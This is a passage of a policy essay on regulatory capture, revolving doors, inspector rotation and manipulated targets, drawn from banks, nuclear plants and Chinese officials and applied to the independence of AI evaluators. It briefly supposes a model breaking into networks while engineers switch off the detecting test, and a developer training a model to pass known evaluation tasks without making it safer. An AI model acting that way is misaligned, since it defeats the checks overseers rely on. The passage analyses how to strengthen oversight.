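Agencies with clustering also issued fewer rules and imposed less paperwork. This is only suggestive, since those agencies differ from others in many ways, such as having more independence and attracting more lobbying. The SEC again offers a better test. After the restriction began to apply there, lawyers who earned more than the threshold, and so had fewer outside options, increased their enforcement activity. Kalmenovitz and colleagues infer that the prospect of outside jobs had made these lawyers lenient. But the lawyers may instead have worked harder for promotion inside the SEC because it had become harder to leave. Job prospects would have changed their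 behaviour under either explanation, but only the first would mean that they had been going easy on future employers.

The researchers then built a model of who joins the government and how leniently they behave. In the model, extending the restriction from one year to two reduces leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the restriction increases leniency by 1.7 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.2 per cent. These effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the rule by staying just below the salary threshold, and a longer restriction gives more of them a reason to do so.

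Better internal checks reduce leniency much more than a longer post-employment restriction does. According to a summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, doubling the chance that a lenient regulator is caught and reprimanded would halve leniency. It would also cut the supply of recruits by 4.1 per cent, because a government job would be less useful as a route to a better one. For every 1 per cent of recruits lost, stronger checks reduce leniency by about 12 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for a longer restriction.

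These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. They changed a good deal in the course of 2023, as the figures in a July draft and in a summary of the April one, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), show:

| Version | Agencies with clustering | Staff who respond | Pay given up | Leniency without the restriction | Recruitment without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 13 | 32% | 5% | almost +3% | +0.07% |
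| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | 15% | +1.3% | +0.1% |
| October 2023 | 33 | 49% | 7.4% | +1.7% | +0.2% |

In every version, many officials give up pay to keep other job options, and the restriction has a small effect. The exact size of either is much less certain.

### Designing a cooling-off rule

The salary threshold is a weakness in Congress as well as at agencies. Since 2007, a similar one-year rule has covered congressional staff who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary, and Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff there also keep their pay below the threshold. A rule based on the work people did would be harder to avoid, because evaluators can turn down a raise more easily than they can hide that they tested a model.

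Restrictions that officials can't avoid may work better. Emery and Faccio cite research by Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva on US state insurance commissioners, 38 per cent of whom moved into the industry after their term. Those who did had been more lenient while in office, and oversight was stricter under laws that limited such moves.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found clear favouritism among patent examiners, but they warn that their results don't justify restricting where examiners can work later. Talented people might not join the patent office if they couldn't use the experience afterwards, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. Cato Institute researchers argue that politicians may stay in office longer if a rule delays the rewards of leaving. A similar effect could help an agency that loses its best people after three years.

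The right rule also depends on the agency, as *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues. A strict revolving-door limit may do more harm than good where much of the work is public and employers hire for skill, but the case for one is stronger where officials make private decisions about a future employer.

Some American limits have also depended on who is president. Earlier presidents imposed ethics pledges on their appointees, but the second Trump administration has not, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Stopping the Revolving Door*. By 2 April 2026 the group had identified at least 47 former lobbyists serving in or nominated for senior political posts. It thinks the previous three administrations' pledges would probably have barred or restricted more than 15 of them.

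### Better postings for better work

A government can also make officials' careers within the civil service depend on their performance. Officials in many countries care a lot about where they work, and a transfer costs the government far less than a bonus.

*Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019) reports a two-year experiment with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab, the Pakistani province where cash bonuses for tax inspectors had raised both revenue and bribes. Inspectors chose their next postings in order of performance, each from the posts that remained.

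The scheme's reward was a choice of workplace, but it still increased the annual growth rate of tax revenue by 30 to 41 per cent. Revenue that would have grown by 10 per cent in a year would have grown by 13 or 14 per cent instead.

The scheme motivates inspectors more when they want the same districts. If three inspectors each prefer a different district, all three will get their first choice whatever their rank, so none has a reason to work harder. If all three want the same district, only the highest-ranked gets it. The incentive is also weak for an inspector so far behind that extra effort won't change the ranking. Khan and colleagues used a model to predict which inspectors would have the strongest incentives, and those inspectors did improve more. This makes it more likely that competition for good postings, and not just researchers' attention, produced the gain.

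A government AI institute could use the same method at little cost by letting evaluators choose their next projects if their past reports had held up best when re-tested. Ranking them by the number of dangers they found would bring back the problem with bounties, since evaluators would have little to find when developers behaved well. The institute should let evaluators choose the subject, such as hacking or biological weapons, but not the developer. Otherwise an evaluator who wanted to work for a particular company could earn the right to test its models.

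### AI evaluators and their next employers

People already move between AI developers and the organizations that check them. The founders of METR and AVERI both used to work at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni went the other way. In 2025 Korbak worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, an AI evaluator. Both later joined OpenAI and were among the researchers it dismissed.

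None of the studies described above examined AI evaluators, so they can't show whether such moves make audits more lenient, but they do suggest which features of the job to consider. As in the patent office, the future employer is often the company under examination, and much of the work involves judgement that outsiders never see. Unlike patent examiners, evaluators publish reports that others in the field read, and developers need people who can find flaws in a model before customers or criminals do. Both give evaluators a reason to be tough, at least in the parts of an audit that other experts can inspect.

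Regulators and auditors who used to work for a developer may also be lenient towards it without wanting anything from it. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a study by the accounting researchers Kubic, Silva and Toynbee of SEC staff who review companies' financial statements. Reviewers who had worked for an audit firm were less likely to detect errors in the accounts of companies that the firm audited. The reviewers had no financial interest in the result, and the bias faded after several years at the SEC.

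The SEC trial lawyers who had come from private firms, however, were not consistently tougher or more lenient than their colleagues. The difference may be that reviewers, unlike trial lawyers, need to doubt a former colleague's work. An AI institute could reasonably keep new recruits from working on their former employer's models for the first few years, if it has enough other work for them.

Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict. Suppose an official still holds $2 million worth of shares in a former employer, and an honest but unfavourable report would lower their price by 3 per cent. That report would cost the official $60,000. If delaying a rival would raise the price, the official also gains by being strict with the rival, which could lead to selective enforcement without any contact with the old employer. Standing aside from that employer's audits would therefore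 not be enough, since the official would still judge its competitors. Selling the shares removes both problems, although employees of private companies can't always sell when they want to.

A strict cooling-off rule could be very expensive for evaluators. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and could earn $700,000 at a developer. A one-year ban on working for developers costs her $500,000 if she stays at her old salary. Over three years of service, that is like a pay cut of about $167,000 a year, which leaves her with $33,000. Few people with other options would accept the job. Limiting the ban to developers whose models she had tested would help in a larger industry, but with half a dozen leading developers, she may well have tested models from all of them.

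The federal rule restricts evaluators less because it bars only contact with the former agency. But it would not stop a former evaluator from telling a developer how the tests work, which is the most worrying thing they could do for it. A developer that knows the tasks can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Confidentiality agreements would help a little, but replacing the tests that a departing evaluator knew in detail would be safer. An institute with high turnover would have to budget for that.

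An evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer should tell her employer and stop working on that developer's models. This is a small burden, but the patent examiners favoured firms where they only hoped to work, and no disclosure rule would reveal that kind of bias.

An overseer could instead repeat an audit on the stored copy of the model if the evaluator joins the developer within two years of auditing it. Evaluators would know about this policy from the start, so softening a report for a future employer would be riskier, while honest evaluators could still take any job. The repeat should also cover dangers that the original audit left out, because evaluators can hide a favour most easily by choosing not to test for something.

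## Inspectors stationed inside a company, and rotation

Evaluators who sit beside a developer's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise the developer, even if they have no hope of working there. In the summer and autumn of 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and California's governor nevertheless proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch developers train a model instead of testing only the finished product.

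### The proposals

Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He offered them desks, badges, company laptops and direct access to Anthropic's employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

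Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic that October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

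Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A bank examiner whose employer also sold services jointly with the bank would have an obvious conflict of interest.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access, but the agreements his company signed on 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to thezvi's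 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to some staff, and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The projects are useful research, but an examiner who must agree the subject in advance is unlikely to find a problem nobody mentioned.

In California, Governor Newsom's September order raised the possibility of requiring developers to host a designated independent verification organization on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that the state's November report recommended ongoing assessment by licensed organizations, which would give regulators their findings without redactions. The assessment would cover training, development and deployment, according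 to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but assessors wouldn't necessarily have to be stationed at the company. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would embed outside evaluators in the leading AI companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which evaluators would make periodic assessments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

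| Arrangement | Evaluators' employer | What they see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR, which takes no fee | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk staff see | The public, after limited redactions |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Accenture, paid by Anthropic | Access like an employee's, with details unsettled in September | Unsettled in September |
| OpenAI's pilots | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | What each project's agreed scope requires | OpenAI and, in part, the public |
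| California's recommendations | Licensed verification organizations | "Sufficient" access at every stage | State regulators, without redactions |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | The company and its most advanced models, periodically | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours if the risk is imminent |

### Better information, weaker judgement

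METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what deep access can add. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, interviewed employees, and compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. It concluded that the public version understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could not have learned this from the public report alone. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this review was separate from the embedded programme, so it is evidence for deep access but not for stationing inspectors permanently inside a company.

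Stationing an evaluator permanently at a company should help most with detecting problems that arise between reviews. In the hospital case, an evaluator on site might hear that the developer's engineers had seen the model break into networks months earlier and had switched off the test that detected it. An evaluator who only visited for reviews would probably never find out. But after getting to know those engineers for a year, the evaluator on site may accept their explanation too readily.

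A better-informed evaluator can lose some independence before the public is worse off. Suppose a visiting inspector notices half of the serious dangers in a company and reports 95 per cent of them, so the public learns of about 48 per cent. A resident inspector who notices 80 per cent does better as long as she reports at least 60 per cent of what she notices. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

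Six people may also be too few to notice much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He added that large banks get teams of resident examiners whose members rotate.

### Examiners inside New York's banks

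Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of those banks. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described examiners who deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own superiors. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen banks capture examiners within three weeks on the job. If that is typical, rotating examiners every few years would be far too slow to prevent it.

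Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months but denied that her finding was the reason. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman. She had secretly recorded many hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. By her account, the pressure came from colleagues and managers at the regulator, so a newcomer on the same team would have faced it too.

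Rotation can also deprive a regulator of knowledge it needs. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported two years later that the New York Fed had earlier recognised risks in that office and planned examinations that it never carried out. In 2011 the New York Fed had reorganised its supervision and replaced most of its team at JPMorgan, losing much of its knowledge of the office. The new examiners may well have been more independent, but they didn't know where the risks were.

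### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Most plants have at least two. They are federal employees who live nearby, can walk through the plant without an escort and answer to an NRC regional office. An inspector may stay at one plant for at most seven years.

The NRC limits inspectors' postings to seven years to keep them objective. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, because seven years is long enough to learn a complicated plant thoroughly but also long enough for an inspector's children to grow up with the managers' children. The NRC can rotate inspectors with little risk to trade secrets because it employs them permanently and the plants usually aren't competing to build a new product.

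Resident inspectors can miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about several symptoms, such as deposits clogging filters, but had not recognised what they meant. The inspectors needed someone who could recognise this kind of corrosion, and a specialist visiting for a week might have helped more than a new resident inspector.

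### Familiar auditors find less

The most direct evidence that auditors get worse with familiarity comes from factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, all by one auditing company. Teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the same factory before. The researchers controlled for how many audits each factory had already had, so improvement at the factories probably doesn't explain the result. Teams also reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when all their members were men, and when the factory paid for the audit.

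The company didn't assign auditors at random, and it may have sent them back to factories where they got on well with the managers. Even so, the finding should worry AI evaluators, who repeatedly review the same few companies. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Different staff may have written them, but a small organisation would struggle to find new reviewers for each of five reviews in 13 months.

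Evidence on accountants is more mixed. In China, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) looked at how often auditors made clients correct their accounts before publication. Corrections were more common in the new partner's first year, which is consistent with a fresh look catching more errors. They were also more common in the departing partner's last year, probably because the partner expected a successor to review the files.

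The second result is more useful for AI. Evaluators have a reason to be careful if they know someone else will soon read their notes, and an overseer can arrange for that without rotating anyone.

In the United States, however, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no sign that audits get worse over a partner's five-year term and little benefit from changing partners. Audit teams worked more hours at the start of a partner's term than later, so rotation added work. American auditors already expect outside inspectors to review some of their files, which may leave less for a new partner to correct.

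### Two supervisors for the same bank

Rotating inspectors within one organisation may not be enough if the organisation itself is lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both supervisors use the same rating scale, and a fixed schedule decides whose turn it is, so a bank can't arrange to have the gentler one in a bad year.

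Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then upgraded banks more often, which undid part of the effect. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when the federal supervisor was in charge. More banks failed in states whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones, which suggests that the stricter ratings were more accurate.

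The researchers found no evidence that state supervisors were hoping for jobs in banking. The difference had more to do with the weight state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with their smaller resources. State officials face the consequences if a local bank stops lending.

An AI evaluator's employer has similar concerns. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If METR replaced all six of its people at Anthropic, their replacements would still work for an organisation that needed Anthropic's cooperation. Alternating between METR and a government institute would change more, if the institute didn't depend on Anthropic for anything.

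### When only a few dozen people can do the work

Placing six evaluators inside each of six leading developers would take 36 people. If each evaluator stayed two years and then spent a year away from the companies before moving to a rival, it would take 54. If they stayed seven years, the limit for nuclear inspectors, before the year away, it would take about 42. METR has fewer than 50 staff in total. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so people with the right skills may be scarcer than money.

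Newcomers also need time to understand a developer's systems. If this takes an evaluator three months, she loses 12.5 per cent of a two-year posting but less than 4 per cent of a seven-year one.

Developers also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it tries to share such details when there is good reason. More rotation between companies would therefore probably mean less access at each. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had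 stolen a key to its account for public models, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

An overseer could avoid some of these problems by replacing one member of each six-person team every four months. Each evaluator would still leave after two years, but five people who knew the company would always remain, unlike at JPMorgan in 2011. But newcomers might pick up the team's habits before they had a chance to question them.

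### Visitors, regulators and readers

A second team from another organisation could visit once a year, read the residents' notes and repeat some of their tests. One team of six could cover the whole industry in 48 weeks by spending eight weeks at each of six developers. Together with the 36 residents, that makes 42 people instead of 54. The residents could stay longer because they would expect somebody to check their work, as the departing Chinese partners did. Clubic reported that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team there is doing, so a visiting team would need an exception to Anthropic's current arrangement.

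Embedded evaluators could also report to a regulator, as California's experts recommend. A developer could still ask for a softer public version of the findings, but the regulator would already have the original. However, engineers may speak less frankly and bring a lawyer if they know that every remark could reach the state. Requiring evaluators to pass on test results and incidents, but not casual remarks, would reduce that problem. Having company employees watch the embedded team at work, which Reuters reports is also under discussion, would make it worse.

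A second reporting line is useful only if the person who receives the reports wants to hear bad news. Segarra reported to a regulator, and says that her superiors there were the obstacle. The NRC lets staff who disagree with their managers file a formal dissent, which other experts then review. An evaluator should have the same option when her employer wants to soften a finding to protect its future access.

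The right to publish does more to protect evaluators from pressure by the developer than from becoming too close to it. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, even though redactions kept it from giving detailed estimates. Under OpenAI's tighter terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This restriction keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also weakens the main advantage of working inside the company, which is hearing things that nobody has written down.

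A resident evaluator who has stopped noticing a problem can't report it, even if she is free to publish. The factory auditors who found fewer problems when they returned may have reported everything they saw. A visiting team could test for this by examining part of the company before reading the residents' notes. If the team finds three serious problems and the residents have recorded only one of them, it is probably time to replace some residents.

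## Holding officials responsible for deaths and pollution

Re-checking, rotation and on-site inspectors are meant to make officials report what they find. A government can also hold officials responsible for what happens in their area, including harm from dangers that nobody reported. Since the early 2000s, China's central government has done this on a very large scale by tying local officials' careers to measured deaths and pollution. Researchers have compared the official figures with satellite data, company records and officials' ages, and found both real improvements and widespread manipulation.

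### Targets that decide careers

China's central government relies on provinces and cities to enforce national rules, and it motivates their leaders mainly through promotion. Until 2004 promotion depended largely on economic growth, so an official had little to gain by closing a dangerous but profitable mine. That year the central government began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths, which the province divided among its cities. In 2005 provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of safety regulators and other local officials whose area exceeded its ceiling. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted them, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015).

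Pollution targets work in a similar way. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) describes how provincial governors signed contracts with the central government setting out how they would cut water pollution. The governors then gave targets to city and county leaders and made meeting those targets a criterion for promotion. One national target for 2006 to 2010 was a 10 per cent cut in chemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water. Similar contracts for air pollution followed in 2014.

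An unwritten rule bars city leaders from promotion once they reach about 57, so researchers can use leaders' ages to test whether the targets work by motivating those who want promotion. If they do, enforcement should change in cities with younger leaders and change little where the leader is too old to be promoted.

Promotion can reward the wrong people if officials report their own results. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) studied mayors who had to enforce China's One Child Policy. The results mayors reported predicted who won promotion, but a measure that nobody had manipulated did not. The researchers think the government wanted to promote on merit and underestimated how hard the results were to verify.

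### Dangerous mines and well-connected companies

Local officials can protect a dangerous mine more easily when they control it. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) examines reforms that moved control of Chinese coal mines from the central government to local governments and back. Death rates were higher under local control. Their 2011 draft used provincial data from 1995 to 2005, but local governments controlled the mines only from 1998 to 2000. Other changes in the industry during those three years could account for some of the difference.

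Fisman and Wang collected data on 276 listed companies in mining, construction, chemicals and other hazardous industries, which reported 1,332 deaths between 2008 and 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a government post of at least that rank. Each year, 8.4 of every 100,000 workers died at connected companies, compared with 2.4 at the others.

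Connected companies were larger and more often state-owned, but the difference remained after adjusting for this, and when comparing the same company in years with and without a connected executive. After a fatal accident, connected companies lost over 8 per cent of their value relative to other companies within 30 trading days. This suggests that they weren't simply hiring former mayors because they expected accidents and wanted help with the aftermath, since their share prices should then have fallen less than other companies'.

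The connections seem to have kept inspectors away until someone died. Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations at companies that had a connected executive in some years but not in others. In years without deaths, such reports appeared in 4.6 per cent of cases without a connected executive and in none with one, though with so few reports, chance could explain the difference. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16 per cent either way.

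Their model shows why a threat to officials' careers might matter most at these companies. Let p be the yearly chance that a company which skips safety measures has a fatal accident. Over two years, the chance of at least one is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). If r is the probability that the company is skipping safety measures, D is what a death would cost the regulator's career and a is the cost of an inspection to the regulator, the regulator inspects only if

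r × p(2 − p) × D > a.

The inspection cost, a, is higher at a connected company because a powerful executive can make trouble for the regulator. Suppose p is 10 per cent, a death costs the regulator the equivalent of $100,000 (D), and an inspection costs $5,000 at an ordinary company and $30,000 at a connected one. Leaving an unsafe company alone then costs the regulator $19,000 on average. The regulator therefore has reason to inspect an ordinary company it moderately suspects, but not a connected company, even one it knows is unsafe. If D doubles to $200,000, the expected loss rises to $38,000, and the regulator may inspect connected companies too.

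### Fewer deaths or fewer reports

In provinces that adopted a "no safety, no promotion" rule during the study, the death rate afterwards was 86 per cent lower at connected companies and 30 per cent lower at the others. Deaths were falling everywhere in those years, so the rules can't explain all of this drop. But provinces adopted them at different times, which helped Fisman and Wang allow for national and provincial trends, and connected companies' excess deaths still largely disappeared. Provinces that relied more on coal were more likely to adopt the rules, so the adopters were not a random sample.

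The data came partly from companies' own reports and partly from the government's safety agency, which relied on companies to report deaths to its local branches. Officials whose careers depended on the count could therefore influence it. Reporting rules can also greatly change such figures. When disclosure rules became stricter in 2008, the share of companies reporting at least one death rose eightfold in a year, which was surely too large a rise to be explained by more dangerous workplaces alone.

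In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the same two researchers examined the death ceilings. If officials had reported honestly, about as many provinces should have been just below their ceiling as just above it. Instead, for each category of accidental death, reports clustered just below the ceiling and dropped off sharply above it. Officials may have saved some lives by closing risky mines when they were close to the ceiling, but they can't control accidents precisely enough to make such a sharp drop likely.

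The clustering is good evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't show how many deaths officials hid. If a province has a ceiling of 500 deaths and reports 495 of its 510, it hides only 3 per cent of them. If all manipulation were like this, a large fall in reported deaths would still be mostly real. But a province that always left out a third of its deaths might produce no clustering, and then nobody would catch it by this method.

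Reported deaths also fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives of their own. These officials may have worked harder on safety, hidden more deaths, or both. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who wants to motivate safety inspectors should imagine being one, and consider how they would manipulate the measures as well as how they would improve safety.

After the promotion rules took effect, connected companies' yearly chance of a pollution fine fell about 15 percentage points below that of other companies. Fisman and Wang suggest that connected companies could no longer use their connections to avoid safety rules, so they used them to avoid environmental rules instead. The estimate is less certain when they compare each company only with itself.

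Competition between officials can weaken their incentive to prevent deaths. Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, found that deaths in coal mine disasters tended to rise and fall together among cities in the same province, whose leaders compete for promotion, but not among neighbouring cities across a provincial border. An official may feel less pressure when rivals also have many deaths, though policies that apply to a whole province could produce the same pattern.

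### Cleaner factories upstream of the monitor

A water monitoring station measures only the pollution that flows past it, so local officials can improve its readings by cleaning up factories just upstream but not those just downstream. Guojun He and colleagues used this difference to measure how much the targets influenced enforcement. They studied factories near 161 stations, which the government had mostly placed according to the river's depth, speed and width, before the readings affected anyone's career.

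Polluting factories just upstream of a water-monitoring station emitted 52 to 57 per cent less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD), than those just downstream. They were also at least 24 per cent less productive, mainly because they had spent money on treatment equipment and cleaner processes that added nothing to their output. The productivity gap appeared only in polluting industries, and only after 2003, when the readings began to affect officials' promotions. It was large in cities whose leader was young enough to be promoted and small in other cities.

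Factories more than about five kilometres upstream were not affected either, because their pollution mostly disperses before it reaches the station. Some of the enforcement was unfair. In 2004, upstream factories paid higher pollution fees than downstream factories even though they polluted less.

Rivers did become cleaner overall. Between 2002 and 2007 the average reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale, and industry's total COD emissions fell by 27.6 per cent between 2000 and 2007. He and colleagues estimate that cutting emissions cost industry over 800 billion yuan in lost output. A similar effort aimed at the most harmful pollution, wherever it occurred, might have done more good for the same money.

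*The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, found that efforts to clean up the Yangtze concentrated on COD and gave officials only weak incentives to deal with other, more harmful pollutants that the targets left out. Stricter rules in some places also pushed polluting industry upstream, which did more damage to everyone downstream.

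### When machines took over the readings

Officials can also report lower pollution without reducing it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of air pollution reports from just before and just after Chinese cities switched to automatic monitors. Changing the equipment should not have changed the actual pollution, but reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed high. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had left out more than a quarter of the pollution.

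Reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the cities, according to the American Economic Association, so a few dishonest officials can't explain the change. Differences between the old and new equipment might explain some of the rise. But in an earlier version of their paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer and more polluted cities, which fits with officials hiding more where the air was worse. The false figures probably harmed people's health, because people searched online for face masks and air filters more once they saw the higher readings.

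Better monitors also increased enforcement. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied 177 cities that received their first national air monitors in 2015. Using more than 55,000 enforcement records, they compared companies near a monitor with those further away in the same city. According to their 2020 draft, the chance of enforcement for an air pollution violation rose by 60 per cent within 10 kilometres of a monitor. The chance was still small. La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, give the published estimate as a rise of 0.33 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.46 per cent.

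Officials concentrated on heavy polluters and gave them stricter penalties, rather than simply punishing whichever companies were near a monitor. Once the monitors were installed, officials also began acting more often when there was little rain to clear the air. Each additional monitor increased enforcement across the whole city by about 20 per cent and reduced pollution by about 3 per cent. Axbard and Deng measured pollution by satellite, so local officials couldn't have faked the reduction.

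The government allocated monitors by a city's population and area, not by how well it was run, so the researchers could compare cities that got more monitors with cities that got fewer. Again, the monitors seemed to work only where the mayor could still hope for promotion.

*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024) found that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2 per cent relative to areas further away. Unlike the water stations, many air monitors are in cities, so cleaning the air around them first may protect a lot of people, though it does little for those who live near a factory on the outskirts.

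### Officials buy from their monitors

Officials could still cheat the automatic monitors. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the machines. In 2016 the central government took the monitors away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. To keep the companies from becoming too close to local officials, it chose them itself, paid their costs and spread each one's work over several provinces.

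*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that cities got around this by buying monitoring equipment and services for other sites from whichever of the six companies monitored them. Among cities and companies that did any business with each other, the chance that a city gave its own monitor a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

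After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its monitors reported fell, but satellite readings didn't change. Enforcement against polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor also fell. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the cities where it occurred. The exact share is uncertain because satellite readings are less precise than ground readings and cities chose when to sign the contracts.

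The reform resembles the central fund for auditors in Gujarat, except that Chinese cities could still pay their monitors for something else. A common fund for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if an evaluator could also sell consulting or software to the developer it tested. Banning such sales would fix this, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban in China might have discouraged companies from bidding to run the monitors. A ban could likewise discourage AI evaluators, who are already in short supply.

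### Favouritism or sensible targeting

An official who inspects one company ten times and another once may be doing the job well. The best evidence on this comes from another experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to go.

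The reform led to more inspections and citations but had little effect on pollution. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues reported that these factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But they became only slightly more compliant, and the regulator found no more extreme polluters than before. An overseer who judged the regulator by its inspections and citations would have wrongly concluded that it had become much more effective.

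When the regulator could choose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator achieved this despite having poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

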